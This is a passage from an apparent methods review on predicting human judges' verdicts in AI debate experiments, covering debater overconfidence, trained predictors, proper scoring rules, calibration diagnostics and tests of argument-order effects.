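*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) tested how well debaters judge their own chances of winning, using ten models in 60 debates on policy questions. Each debate had three rounds of simultaneous speeches. After each speech, the debater privately stated its chance of winning from 0 to 100.

Before seeing any opposing argument, the debaters gave themselves a 72.9% chance on average. By the last round this had risen to 83.3%.

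These forecasts average 83.3%, which is about 33 points too high regardless of who won. Only one side can win a debate, so the two sides' probabilities must add up to 100%, and the average success rate of all debaters is exactly 50%.

In 37 of the 60 debates (61.7%), both sides ended with more than 75% confidence. This can happen in a single debate even between good forecasters, because each debater stated its confidence before seeing the opponent's latest speech and so had different information. Prasad and Nguyen go too far, then, when they call it a logical impossibility. But good forecasters can't both be this optimistic so often. Those 37 debates contain 74 forecasts above 75% and only 37 wins. In the most favourable case, exactly one debater in each of the other 23 debates was above 75% and won. Even then, only 60 of the 97 forecasts above 75% would have come true, or 62%.

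Researchers can apply the same check to stand-ins and observers by asking separately for each side's chance of winning. Both questions must be about the same version of the debate. In the running example, A wins 65% of verdicts when A goes first, and B wins 55% when B goes first. These add up to 120%, and the extra 20 points are the order gap.

Forecasts that add up to 100% can still be bad. A predictor that gives every side 50% passes this check but is useless for telling debates apart. A predictor that gives 90% to a side with a 10% chance of winning, and 10% to its opponent, also passes.

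The overconfidence persisted when models debated copies of themselves, with average confidence rising from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the researchers also told the debaters that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their average confidence started at 50.0% but still rose to 57.1%. Asking the debaters to think about how the opponent could win limited the rise to 3 points, although their confidence started at 67%. One possible cause is training on human feedback, which earlier research had linked to models expressing high certainty even when wrong. Prasad and Nguyen also cite a study that found similar overconfidence in American college debaters, who put their own chances of winning at 65% on average.

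The difference between two debaters' forecasts might still be useful. If A gives itself a 90% chance of winning and B gives itself 80%, rescaling the two to add up to 100% gives A about 53%. It is unknown whether that figure would predict human verdicts, because the study used only AI judges. Those judges often disagreed with one another and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate.

### Predictors trained on human decisions

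Training lets researchers fit the forecast to what people actually do. One way to set this up comes from item response theory, which testing organisations use to estimate the difficulty of exam questions. In an exam, the chance of a correct answer depends on the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. For a debate, we can replace ability with how far a judge already leans towards A:

logit P(judge j votes for A in debate i) = lean(j) − difficulty(i)

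The difficulty of A's case is the lean at which a judge has an even chance of voting for A. Suppose the difficulty is 0.5. A neutral judge, with a lean of 0, then has a 38% chance of voting for A, and a judge with a lean of 1 has a 62% chance. If half the judges are neutral and half have a lean of 1, the persuasion probability is 50%.

To forecast a new debate, researchers need to estimate its difficulty without any verdicts on it. They can model difficulty as a weighted sum of text features, such as how many of the opponent's points a side leaves unanswered or how much evidence it quotes, and fit the weights to verdicts on earlier debates. They then add the order term from the paired-comparison model to get a forecast for each version of the debate. If they expect order to matter more in some debates than in others, they can let that term depend on the features too.

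This approach treats the judge and the text separately, which helps when a predictor is applied to a new population. Researchers can estimate a judge's lean from verdicts only if that person judges several debates on related questions. If each person judges only one debate, researchers have to use the answer the judge gave beforehand. The text will matter more on some questions and the judge on others. In the answer-checking experiment by Recchia and colleagues, questions differed more than people did, while on debate.org the voter's existing opinions provided much of the information.

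#### Ratings as features

Language models can also supply the features that another model uses to predict persuasion. Hoang, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection*, used 3,456 ChangeMyView posts for training and 807 for testing, each with one successful and one unsuccessful reply. Three language models rated every reply from one to five on eight qualities, including how interesting, truthful and shareable it was. The researchers trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each predict the outcome, on these ratings and a predicted change of belief from a separate set of experiments. The share of trees predicting success can serve as a probability.

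| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Formula based on word counts | 56.5% |
| Asking a model directly which reply is more persuasive | 57% to 65% |
| Random forest on a model's ratings | 73% to 83% |

Gemma2 was the weakest of the three models when asked directly, at 57%, but its ratings worked best, at 82% to 83%. If this result holds up, models detect things that matter to people but combine them badly when choosing a winner. Training on human outcomes would then fix much of the problem, and the 59% that Chen and colleagues found would be far below what is possible on this forum.

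The gain may be inflated. The models rated both replies in the same prompt, labelled as the first and second comment, and Hoang and colleagues don't report randomising which came first. If the successful reply was usually in the same position, and a model tended to rate that position differently, the forest could have learned to recognise the position from the ratings. Repeating the ratings with the two replies swapped would show whether this happened. Any predictor of order gaps needs the same check, because a position effect in the ratings would look like knowledge of human judges.

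Truthfulness was among the least useful ratings. The researchers suggest that replies on the forum may not vary much in accuracy.

#### Probes on a model's activations

A probe makes a forecast from the model's activations, the internal numbers computed while it processes a text, rather than from the model's written answer. A linear probe converts a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability. Running it takes very little compute once the activations are available, but it requires access to the model's internals.

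Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained probes on a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, with roughly 100 synthetic conversations for each outcome. They then tested the probes on conversations, averaging 20 turns, in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity. The probes separated donors from non-donors poorly in the first seven turns and best at turns 8, 10 and 12, when people typically said whether they would donate. In synthetic conversations, where the decision came at the end, performance stayed low until the final turns and then jumped.

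The probe seems mostly to have recognised a decision that someone had already expressed. That helps find the moment of persuasion in a long transcript, but it is not forecasting. An AI debate transcript normally contains no remarks from the judge, so a probe would not have this clue. The test may also have been easier than it looks, because the researchers used another model to write extra examples of failed persuasion, and a probe might pick up differences in style between those and the real chats.

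Researchers could train a probe on the activations at the end of each debate transcript, using human verdicts as the labels. They should train and test it on different debates, since a probe trained on one version of a debate may recognise the other version by its wording.

#### Verdicts to train on

The full debate.org collection contains 195,724 votes on 78,376 debates. That is plenty for learning what voters on the site find convincing, but it averages fewer than three votes per debate, and each debate appears in only one order. A predictor trained only on these votes would therefore have the same trouble separating an argument's strength from the effect of its position as one trained on the detective stories.

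A practical compromise is to learn the strength of arguments from a large collection of them and the effect of order from a smaller set of order-swapped AI debates. With 50 debates and 20 verdicts on each, researchers could fit an average order term and perhaps one or two features that change it. They couldn't fit a separate weight for each of the thousands of numbers in a model's activations, because a predictor with that many weights would mostly memorise which side won.

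## Scoring forecasts for calibration and discrimination

A predictor that has memorised its training debates may do badly on new ones, so researchers need to score its forecasts on debates it hasn't seen. They also need many verdicts, because one verdict can't show whether a 65% forecast was right. A predictor is well calibrated if sides given a 65% chance of winning win about 65% of the time. It discriminates well if winning sides tend to get higher forecasts than losing sides. A predictor can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse.

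### Scores that reward honest probabilities

Suppose researchers record y = 1 when a judge votes for the side presented first and y = 0 otherwise, and p is the forecast probability that y = 1. The two standard scores for one verdict are:

Brier score = (p − y)²

log score = −ln(p) if y = 1, and −ln(1 − p) if y = 0

Researchers average the Brier and log scores over all the verdicts, and lower is better for both. A forecaster who always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of 0.693.

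Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, class both scores as strictly proper, which means that only the true probability gives the best expected score. If the true probability is q, the expected Brier score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero only when p = q. The expected log score is −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its derivative with respect to p is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), so the score falls until p reaches q and rises afterwards.

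In the running example, A wins 65% of verdicts when judges read it first. The table shows the average score that different forecasts for that version would get. The last column uses the absolute error, which is the distance between p and y.

| Forecast | Brier score | Log score | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 65% | 0.228 | 0.647 | 0.455 |
| 80% | 0.250 | 0.708 | 0.410 |
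| 100% | 0.350 | infinite | 0.350 |

Absolute error rewards a forecaster for claiming certainty. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the improper measures for this reason. Accuracy depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls, so it scores forecasts of 51% and 99% the same.

The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does. If a stand-in judge votes for A in all 100 runs, the forecast is 100%, and one human vote for B makes the average log score infinite. Researchers who use the log score should set limits on the forecasts in advance, such as 1% and 99%.

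Even a perfect predictor gets a Brier score well above zero, because people disagree. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56% of the time. If a random judge picks one of the arguments with probability q, two random judges disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), so a 44% disagreement rate means that q(1 − q) averages 0.22. If debate judges disagreed as often, a predictor that always gave the correct probability would score 0.22, while one that always answered 50% would score 0.25. A small difference in Brier score can therefore be a large share of the possible improvement.

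### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

An invented predictor forecasts 100 verdicts and gives the side presented first a 20%, 50% or 80% chance each time.

| Forecast | Verdicts | Votes for the side presented first | Observed share | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30 | 9 | 30% | 6.6 |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 50% | 10.0 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 6.6 |

The squared errors add up to 23.2, so the Brier score is 0.232. The log score is 0.661. Both are slightly better than the scores from always answering 50%, but they don't show what the predictor does well or badly.

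A decomposition that Murphy published in 1973 separates the Brier score into reliability, resolution and uncertainty:

Brier score = Σ w(p − q)² − Σ w(q − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

For each group of equal forecasts, p is the forecast, w is the group's share of all verdicts, and q is now the observed share of votes for the first side. The overall share of votes for the first side is ȳ. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) starts its derivation from the algebra above, which gives each group an average squared error of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The average of q(1 − q) over the groups, weighted by w, equals ȳ(1 − ȳ) minus the variance of q between groups, and that variance is the resolution.

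- Reliability is 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0² + 0.3 × 0.1² = 0.006. Despite its name, it is a penalty for miscalibration, so lower is better.
- Resolution is 0.3 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0² + 0.3 × 0.2² = 0.024. It measures how far the forecasts separate debates with different results, so higher is better.
- Uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It depends only on the verdicts, and it is the score of a forecaster who always states the overall share.

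The total is 0.006 − 0.024 + 0.25 = 0.232. A forecast beats always predicting the overall share only if its resolution is larger than its reliability penalty (*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, 2013).

The formula is exact when forecasts take only a few values. If they can take any value, researchers have to group similar ones, and the three parts then add up to the score of the grouped forecasts, not the original ones, according to *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026). Leaving them ungrouped doesn't help, because when every forecast is different and has one verdict, each observed share is 0 or 1. The reliability penalty then equals the whole Brier score, and resolution equals uncertainty.

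Debate experiments usually collect several verdicts for each forecast, which can be grouped by forecast, but small groups inflate both the reliability and resolution terms. With five judges per version of a closely matched debate, the observed share of verdicts for one side typically differs from the true share by about 22 percentage points. Even perfect forecasts would then show a reliability penalty of about 0.05, eight times the figure in the example. Resolution rises by about the same amount, so the two errors roughly cancel and the total score is still usable, although the separate terms are not.

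### Reliability diagrams and recalibration

A reliability diagram plots each group's forecast on the horizontal axis and its observed share on the vertical axis. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. The invented predictor's points, (20, 30), (50, 50) and (80, 70), form a line flatter than the diagonal. A flatter line is the usual sign of overconfidence because the results are less extreme than the forecasts.

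A calibration diagram can depend heavily on how researchers group the forecasts. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey in Niger and got very different diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 groups. They recommend isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the forecast rises. It merges neighbouring forecasts wherever a higher forecast has a lower observed frequency, so researchers don't have to choose the groups. Their uncertainty bands assume independent cases, but verdicts on the same debate are not independent.

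With less data, researchers can summarise calibration in two numbers by fitting a logistic recalibration:

logit P(y = 1) = a + b × logit(p)

For calibrated forecasts, the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 1. A slope below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too cautious. In the example, the intercept is 0 and the slope is ln(0.7/0.3) / ln(0.8/0.2) = 0.61.

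To see whether forecasts are too high or too low on average, researchers usually refit the intercept with the slope fixed at 1. A negative intercept means the forecasts are too high, as the debaters' estimates of their own chances were. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a heart-disease model that had both faults when tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, with an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63. With that intercept and a slope of 1, events forecast at 50% would happen 26% of the time.

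For debates, the intercept is informative only if researchers score only one side of each verdict. If they score both sides and the two forecasts add up to 100%, every overestimate for one side is an equal underestimate for the other, so the intercept is always zero. Always scoring the side presented first shows whether the predictor overrates first speakers in general.

In the same 2019 paper, Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. With fewer, they consider it defensible to report only the calibration intercept and slope. A debate study may need more than 400 verdicts, because 400 verdicts on 20 debates contain less information than 400 independent cases.

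### Why expected calibration error can mislead

Many machine-learning papers report expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between forecasts and observed shares, weighted by the size of each group. In the example it is 0.3 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 6 percentage points. If researchers put all 100 verdicts in a single group, the average forecast and the observed share would both be 50%, so the ECE would be zero even though the forecasts would be just as overconfident.

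Too many groups cause the opposite problem by making calibrated forecasts look miscalibrated. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model and measured its ECE on samples of 200 cases, using 15 groups of equal width. The measured ECE was consistently large, although the true error was zero. Each group's observed share varies by chance, and ECE uses absolute values, so these deviations add up instead of cancelling out.

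In a debate study, sample size alone could easily distort the expected calibration error (ECE). With 200 independent verdicts on closely matched debates, divided into ten groups of 20, perfect forecasts would have an ECE of about 9 percentage points. With 2,000 verdicts, it would be about 3 points, so a predictor tested on the larger sample would look three times better calibrated.

Roelofs and colleagues found less bias in estimates of expected calibration error (ECE) when each group of forecasts had the same number of cases. Researchers can also simulate verdicts from the predictor's own forecasts many times, compute the ECE each time, and check whether the observed ECE is unusually large by comparison. If perfectly calibrated forecasts would often produce an ECE of 9 points, observing 9 points is no evidence of miscalibration.

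### AUC and the ability to rank

AUC depends only on the ranking of the forecasts, not their size. It is the chance that a randomly chosen verdict for the first side had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen verdict against it, with ties counting as half.

The example has 50 verdicts for the first side and 50 against, which makes 2,500 pairs of one verdict from each group. The verdict for the first side has the higher forecast in 20 × 21 + 21 × 21 + 21 × 20 = 1,281 pairs. The forecasts are equal in 9 × 21 + 20 × 20 + 21 × 9 = 778 pairs. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is (1,281 + 389) / 2,500, or 0.67.

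AUC depends only on how the forecasts are ranked, so dividing every forecast by 100 would leave it unchanged. Forecasts of 0.2%, 0.5% and 0.8% would be far too low for these debates, but their AUC would still be 0.67.

The next table compares four predictors on the same verdicts. Suppose the observed shares of 30%, 50% and 70% are also the true persuasion probabilities.

| Forecasts for the three groups | Reliability penalty | Resolution | Brier score | AUC |
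|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| 20%, 50%, 80% | 0.006 | 0.024 | 0.232 | 0.67 |
| 1%, 50%, 99% | 0.050 | 0.024 | 0.276 | 0.67 |
| 30%, 50%, 70% | 0 | 0.024 | 0.226 | 0.67 |

The constant forecast is perfectly calibrated and can't tell any debate from another. The predictor that answers 1%, 50% and 99% ranks the debates perfectly, yet its overconfidence gives it a worse Brier score than the constant forecast. (Its AUC is not 1 because judges disagree about the same debate, and no ranking of debates can remove that disagreement.)

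Recalibration corrects overconfidence. Applying the fitted slope of 0.61 turns forecasts of 20% and 80% into 30% and 70%, which lowers the Brier score from 0.232 to 0.226. It can't improve the ranking, because it keeps the forecasts in the same order. It also can't help the constant forecast, which gives every debate the same probability. Researchers should fit the recalibration curve to verdicts on development debates and apply it unchanged to the test debates, so that the corrected forecasts don't use the verdicts they are scored against.

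The rain forecasts that Dimitriadis and colleagues analysed show why this distinction matters when choosing a predictor. The raw forecast from a European weather centre had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from always stating the overall frequency of rain. But its discrimination term (0.044) was larger than those of two competitors that scored 0.232 and 0.234. Without its miscalibration term of 0.066, it would have scored 0.200 and beaten both, even if they had been recalibrated too. That figure is somewhat optimistic, because the correction was fitted and scored on the same 86 days, but discarding the forecast because of its raw score would probably have been a mistake. If a language model has a poor Brier score on debates, it is likewise worth checking how much of the score comes from miscalibration before rejecting the model.

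### Calibrated predictors and calibrated judges

A predictor's calibration is how well its forecasts match the verdicts, while a judge's calibration is how well the judge's confidence matches the truth. If a predictor forecasts that 80% of judges will vote for a false answer, and 80% do, the predictor is well calibrated for that debate. But if those judges were 90% sure of the false answer, they were badly miscalibrated.

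The Brier scores in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* measure judges' confidence about disputed COVID-19 claims before and after they read the arguments.

| Protocol | Judges correct, before and after | Brier score, before and after | Brier score if every judge had stated the group's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% and 70.1% | 0.272 and 0.231 | 0.233 and 0.210 |
| Consultancy | 61.4% and 60.0% | 0.266 and 0.335 | 0.237 and 0.240 |

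The last column is the uncertainty term, calculated from the accuracy figures. Over half of the improvement with debate (0.023 of 0.041) matches the drop in this term, which fell because judges were right more often. The rest reflects better use of the confidence scale. After the debate, the judges would still have scored better if they had all stated 70% confidence.

Accuracy hardly changed with consultancy, so almost all of the deterioration came from confidence that did not match the truth. In both protocols, judges were overconfident when they reported confidence above 80%. The comparison between protocols isn't entirely fair, because the researchers chose the 51 debate judges from the 68 consultancy judges partly for their thoughtful engagement. But the two groups' initial scores were close, so selection probably doesn't explain most of the difference.

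Judges' confidence can also discriminate between right and wrong verdicts without being calibrated. When Carro and colleagues kept only the verdicts with confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%, but only 27.6% of verdicts remained. The judges were still overconfident in these verdicts if their ratings are read as probabilities. Michael and colleagues found similar overconfidence among judges who stated 90% to 100%, while judges of debates between humans were underconfident below that range.

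Signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for radar and psychologists later adapted to the study of perception, offers another way to measure judges. Each judge would mark individual claims in a debate as true or false. Researchers would then calculate the judge's sensitivity:

d′ = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. A trusting judge who accepts 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones has a d′ of about 1.1, as does a suspicious judge who accepts 60% and 20%. The two judges are equally good at telling true claims from false ones and differ only in how readily they believe. Using d′ in AI debate is still an untested proposal, and it requires researchers to know which claims are true. d′ would help explain judges' errors, but it wouldn't measure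 how well a predictor forecasts their verdicts.

### Testing on new debates and topics

As with probes, researchers should keep both versions of a debate, and all their verdicts, in the same set, either training or test.

Holding out whole topics is a stricter test than holding out individual questions. The 100 questions in Carro and colleagues' 2026 study came from only ten topics, and the debaters had to follow a consistent line of reasoning throughout each topic. If a predictor were trained on nine questions about supersonic aircraft, its training data would already include much of the argument in the tenth. Testing it on a new topic gives a better estimate of how it would perform in use, although ten topics are too few for a precise estimate.

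If researchers have to use published verdicts, they can check for signs that a language model has memorised them. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes such a check on ChangeMyView. The model judges the same anonymised exchange twice, but only one of the prompts names the forum and explains how the forum marks success. If naming the forum improves the forecasts, the model may be recalling outcomes, or it may be using general knowledge about what the forum's users like. The check can therefore suggest memorisation but not prove it.

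### Intervals that respect debates and judges

When 50 debates receive 20 verdicts each, the thousand scores are not independent, because a predictor that misjudges a debate loses points on all 20 of that debate's verdicts. If the scores for two verdicts on the same debate have a correlation of 0.1, the thousand verdicts give about as much information on the average score as 345 independent ones.

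Researchers can account for this with a bootstrap. They draw 50 debates at random from the 50, allowing repeats, and keep both versions of each debate and all its verdicts. They recalculate the score, repeat the process a few thousand times, and report the range containing the middle 95% of results. To compare two predictors, they calculate the difference between their scores on each set of 50 drawn. The interval for this difference is often much narrower than one would expect from the intervals for the separate scores, because a hard debate worsens both predictors' scores.

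If each person judged several debates, researchers should resample the judges as well as the debates. Each verdict's weight is then the number of times its debate was drawn multiplied by the number of times its judge was drawn. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, accuracy and calibration varied among the 21 judges, though less with debate than with consultancy, so a different 21 people could have produced a different score for the same predictor.

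*Have You Been Convinced?* (2026) predicted success on ChangeMyView from the structure of the arguments, with an AUC of 0.564 and an interval from 0.503 to 0.618. The true AUC could be barely better than guessing, which the single estimate doesn't show. Pooled scores can also hide errors that depend on presentation, so researchers need to compute scores separately for each argument order as well.

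### Forecasts a predictor should beat

The simplest baseline is the base rate, the share of verdicts the first side won in the training debates. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) calls a forecaster who always gives this number "lazy". If first speakers win 61% of verdicts, as they did in the detective-story study, a constant forecast of 61% has a Brier score of 0.238. A predictor that scores 0.245 does better than a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25, but worse than the base rate.

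A skill score expresses improvement over a baseline as 1 minus the predictor's Brier score divided by the baseline's. The invented predictor's skill is 1 − 0.232/0.250, or 7%, rising to 10% after recalibration. The maximum is 100%, but at the 56% agreement rate in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, even perfectly accurate probabilities would score only about 12%.

A length-only model, which forecasts the verdict solely from the ratio of the two sides' word counts, is a harder baseline to beat. Chen and colleagues found that longer replies on ChangeMyView are more likely to persuade, and in *ARGUS* (2026) this held after controlling for the author and the amount of storytelling. Models can gain accuracy from this pattern without understanding the arguments. *PerSo* (2026) tested models on 200 pairs of Reddit replies, then removed 33 pairs in which the successful reply was about five times longer or more,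 and every model's accuracy fell modestly. Word limits should weaken this baseline in AI debates, but it takes almost no computation to run.

Researchers should also ask people to forecast the verdicts. The forecasters would read each debate in the same order as the judges, then estimate what percentage of judges will vote for the first side. It isn't clear that forecasters need to be experts. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) reports that campaign professionals were no better than laypeople at predicting the effects of 172 political messages. *Politicizing mask-wearing* compared 1,034 forecasters of public-health messages and found that academics and practitioners did better than laypeople. Neither study involved debates, so a sensible baseline would include laypeople from the judges' population and, if the budget allows,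 some debate researchers.

The mask-wearing forecasts were correlated with the real effects, but every group of forecasters overestimated those effects. Human forecasts may therefore need recalibration as much as models' forecasts do. If researchers recalibrate only the model's forecasts, the model could score better than people even if people were better at telling which arguments would persuade.

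## Testing whether forecasts follow a change of order

A predictor can beat all of these baselines without accounting for argument order. In the running example, A wins 65% of verdicts when judges read it first and 45% when they read it second. The table compares three sets of forecasts for A, scored on equal numbers of verdicts in each order.

| Forecasts for A, first and second | Average forecast | Brier score | AUC |
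|---|---|---|---|
| 65% and 45% (correct) | 55% | 0.2375 | 0.60 |
| 55% and 55% (ignores order) | 55% | 0.2475 | 0.50 |
| 45% and 65% (order effect reversed) | 55% | 0.2775 | 0.40 |

A wins 55% of all verdicts, which matches the average forecast in every row. The predictor that ignores order is also calibrated in the usual sense, because A wins 55% of the verdicts for which it forecasts 55%. Yet its forecasts are 10 points too low when A goes first and 10 points too high when A goes second.

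### Why pooled scores miss the error

For one debate with equal numbers of verdicts in each order, the forecasts add this much to the best possible Brier score:

(error in A's average win rate)² + (error in the order gap / 2)²

If A's win rate differs by 20 points between the two orders, ignoring order adds 0.01 to a forecast's mean squared error. Misjudging A's average win rate by 15 points adds 0.0225. A predictor that ignores order but gets the average within 5 points therefore scores better than one that gets the gap exactly right but the average wrong by 15.

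Smaller gaps are even easier to miss. If true gaps average zero with a standard deviation of 10 points, ignoring them worsens the score by only 0.0025. With 1,000 independent verdicts, the difference in score between a perfect predictor and one that ignores order has a standard error of about 0.0016, so a study of that size could easily fail to detect the difference.

Scoring the forecast for whichever side goes first, instead of always scoring A, reveals part of the problem. The predictor that ignores order gives the first speaker a 55% chance of winning when that is A and 45% when it is B, but those speakers win 65% and 55% of the time, so its forecasts are 10 points too low. However, if the test set also contains a debate with a gap of −20 points, the errors in the two debates cancel and the average forecast looks right.

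Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found a similar problem in a climate-psychology experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries. Three language models simulated each participant's responses. Their typical error on individual responses was 24 to 26 points, slightly more than the 23 to 24 points for simple regression models. But their error in estimating how much each intervention changed the responses was roughly 9 points, compared with 4 for the regression models.

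Showing the models examples from similar respondents gave the best fit to individual responses in all three models, but it increased the error in the predicted effects of the interventions in eight of nine comparisons. The models were small and are now old, so newer ones may have smaller errors. Still, a team that picks its debate predictor by pooled Brier score risks choosing one that is worse at predicting the effect of argument order.

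### Calibration and discrimination within each order

Scoring the two orders separately is an easy improvement. Researchers choose one side of each debate as the reference, such as the side defending the true answer. They then compare the average forecast for that side with the share of verdicts it wins, once for the versions where it goes first and once for those where it goes second.

The average of the two errors is how much the predictor overrates the reference side overall. The error when that side goes first minus the error when it goes second is how much the predictor overestimates the average order gap. The predictor that ignores order has errors of −10 and +10, so it rates the side correctly overall but underestimates the gap by 20 points. A predictor with errors of +8 and +8 would overrate the side by 8 points but get the average gap right.

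Researchers can also fit the recalibration slope separately for each order. A slope near 1 in one order and 0.5 in the other would mean that the forecasts are too extreme only in the second case. This could happen if a team developed its predictor on debates that all had the same order, like the detective stories.

AUC within one order measures how well the predictor distinguishes between debates. In the running example, the correct forecasts have a pooled AUC of 0.60 but an AUC of 0.50 within each order, because there is only one debate and all judges who see it in the same order have the same forecast. The pooled AUC is above 0.50 only because it also compares forecasts between the two orders.

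AUC can be high within both orders even if the predictor has the order effect backwards, because adding or subtracting the same bonus for every first speaker doesn't change the ranking within an order. A pooled AUC well below the AUC in either order is a sign that the predictor has the order effect wrong.

All of these checks can miss order effects that differ between debates and average to zero. To find such effects, researchers have to compare the two versions of each debate.

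### Comparing predicted and observed gaps

The comparison is a regression in which each debate contributes one point:

observed gap = α + β × predicted gap + error

Ideal forecasts have an intercept α of 0 and a slope β of 1. Suppose four debates have true gaps of 0, 10, 30 and 40 percentage points, and researchers observe them without noise. The table shows the regression results for several predictors. Typical error is the root mean square error in percentage points.

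| Predicted gaps | Intercept | Slope | Typical error | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 30, 40 | 0 | 1 | 0 | None |
| −20, −10, 10, 20 | 20 | 1 | 20 | Every gap is 20 points too low |
| 0, 5, 15, 20 | 0 | 2 | 13 | Gaps are half their true size |
| 0, 20, 60, 80 | 0 | 0.5 | 25 | Gaps are twice their true size |
| 40, 30, 10, 0 | 40 | −1 | 32 | The average is right, but the debates are in reverse order |
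| 20, 20, 20, 20 | – | – | 16 | The average is right, but the debates all look the same |

Medical researchers use a similar regression to check predictions of how much each patient will benefit from a treatment. *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions* (2022) interprets a slope below 1 as overfitting, where the predicted effects vary too much, and a slope above 1 as underfitting.

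The intercept is hard to interpret when the slope isn't 1. In the fifth row it is 40, although the predictor predicts the average gap exactly. *Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests* (2019) avoids this problem by using one coefficient for the average effect and another for how individual effects differ from it. In a debate study, researchers can simply report the average observed gap minus the average predicted gap alongside the slope.

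Language models' forecasts of other experiments suggest that slopes below 1 will be common. In *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 US survey experiments covering 469 effects. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, and an earlier version of the study, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85. The predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts but systematically too large. Order gaps may be harder to predict, because those experiments tested many different treatments, while every order gap comes from the same small change.

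Researchers can correct exaggerated gaps if the predictor at least ranks the debates well:

corrected gap = average observed gap + β × (predicted gap − average predicted gap)

For the predictor that doubles every gap, a forecast of 80 becomes 20 + 0.5 × (80 − 40) = 40, which is correct. *Attenuated Heterogeneity in Fixed-Effects Causal Forests, and a Cross-Fitted Correction* (2026) uses the same kind of formula to correct predictions that vary too little, which is the opposite fault. Researchers should fit this correction on development debates, like other recalibrations.

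### Knowing the average and knowing the debates

A predictor may correctly estimate that first speakers gain 20 points on average without identifying which debates have large gaps. *Causal isotonic calibration for heterogeneous treatment effects* (2023) points out that predicting the same effect for every case can be well calibrated and still give no useful information about how cases differ.

The baseline for the harder task is therefore one constant gap for all debates, estimated from the training set. Its typical error in the table is 16 points, which is lower than the error of the predictor that doubles every gap, even though the doubled gaps rank the debates perfectly. Correcting for the doubling would make that predictor's error much lower than the baseline's.

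If every debate had the same gap, the slope would be zero for any predictor whose forecasts varied. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026), a study of loan terms, uses this fact to test whether a treatment's effect differs between people. A slope reliably above zero on new debates would show that the gaps differ and that the predictor can partly identify where they are large. A slope near zero could mean that the gaps are nearly equal or that the predictor failed to detect the differences.

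A simpler version of the test splits the debates at the median predicted gap and compares the average observed gap in the two halves. Suppose there are 50 debates with 10 judges per order, and the true gaps are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. With perfect forecasts, the two averages would differ by about 16 points, with a standard error of 6 or 7.

A constant order term on the logit scale is a stronger baseline than a constant gap in points. It gives close debates larger gaps than lopsided ones, as in the paired-comparison model. A predictor that beats the constant gap but not this baseline may only have learned which debates are close.

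### The limit set by judge noise

The noise in small panels' verdicts limits how closely even a perfect predictor can match the observed gaps. In a closely matched debate with n judges per order, its variance is about 0.5/n. If the true gaps have a standard deviation of s, the highest correlation a predictor can expect with the observed gaps is:

maximum correlation = s / √(s² + 0.5/n)

The next table uses a standard deviation of 10 points, so s is 0.10.

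| Judges per order | Standard error of one gap | Maximum correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 points | 0.30 |
| 10 | 22 points | 0.41 |
| 20 | 16 points | 0.53 |
| 50 | 10 points | 0.71 |
| 100 | 7 points | 0.82 |

With five judges per order, a measured correlation of 0.21 would be impressive, since it implies a correlation of about 0.7 with the true gaps. But it would also be very uncertain, because on 50 debates even a perfect predictor's measured correlation could easily fall between 0.02 and 0.53.

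Noise in the observed gaps doesn't bias the slope, which is the covariance of the observed and predicted gaps divided by the variance of the predicted gaps. Chance differences between judges are unrelated to the forecasts, so on average they leave the covariance unchanged. They do increase the spread of the observed gaps, which weakens the correlation because its formula divides by that spread.

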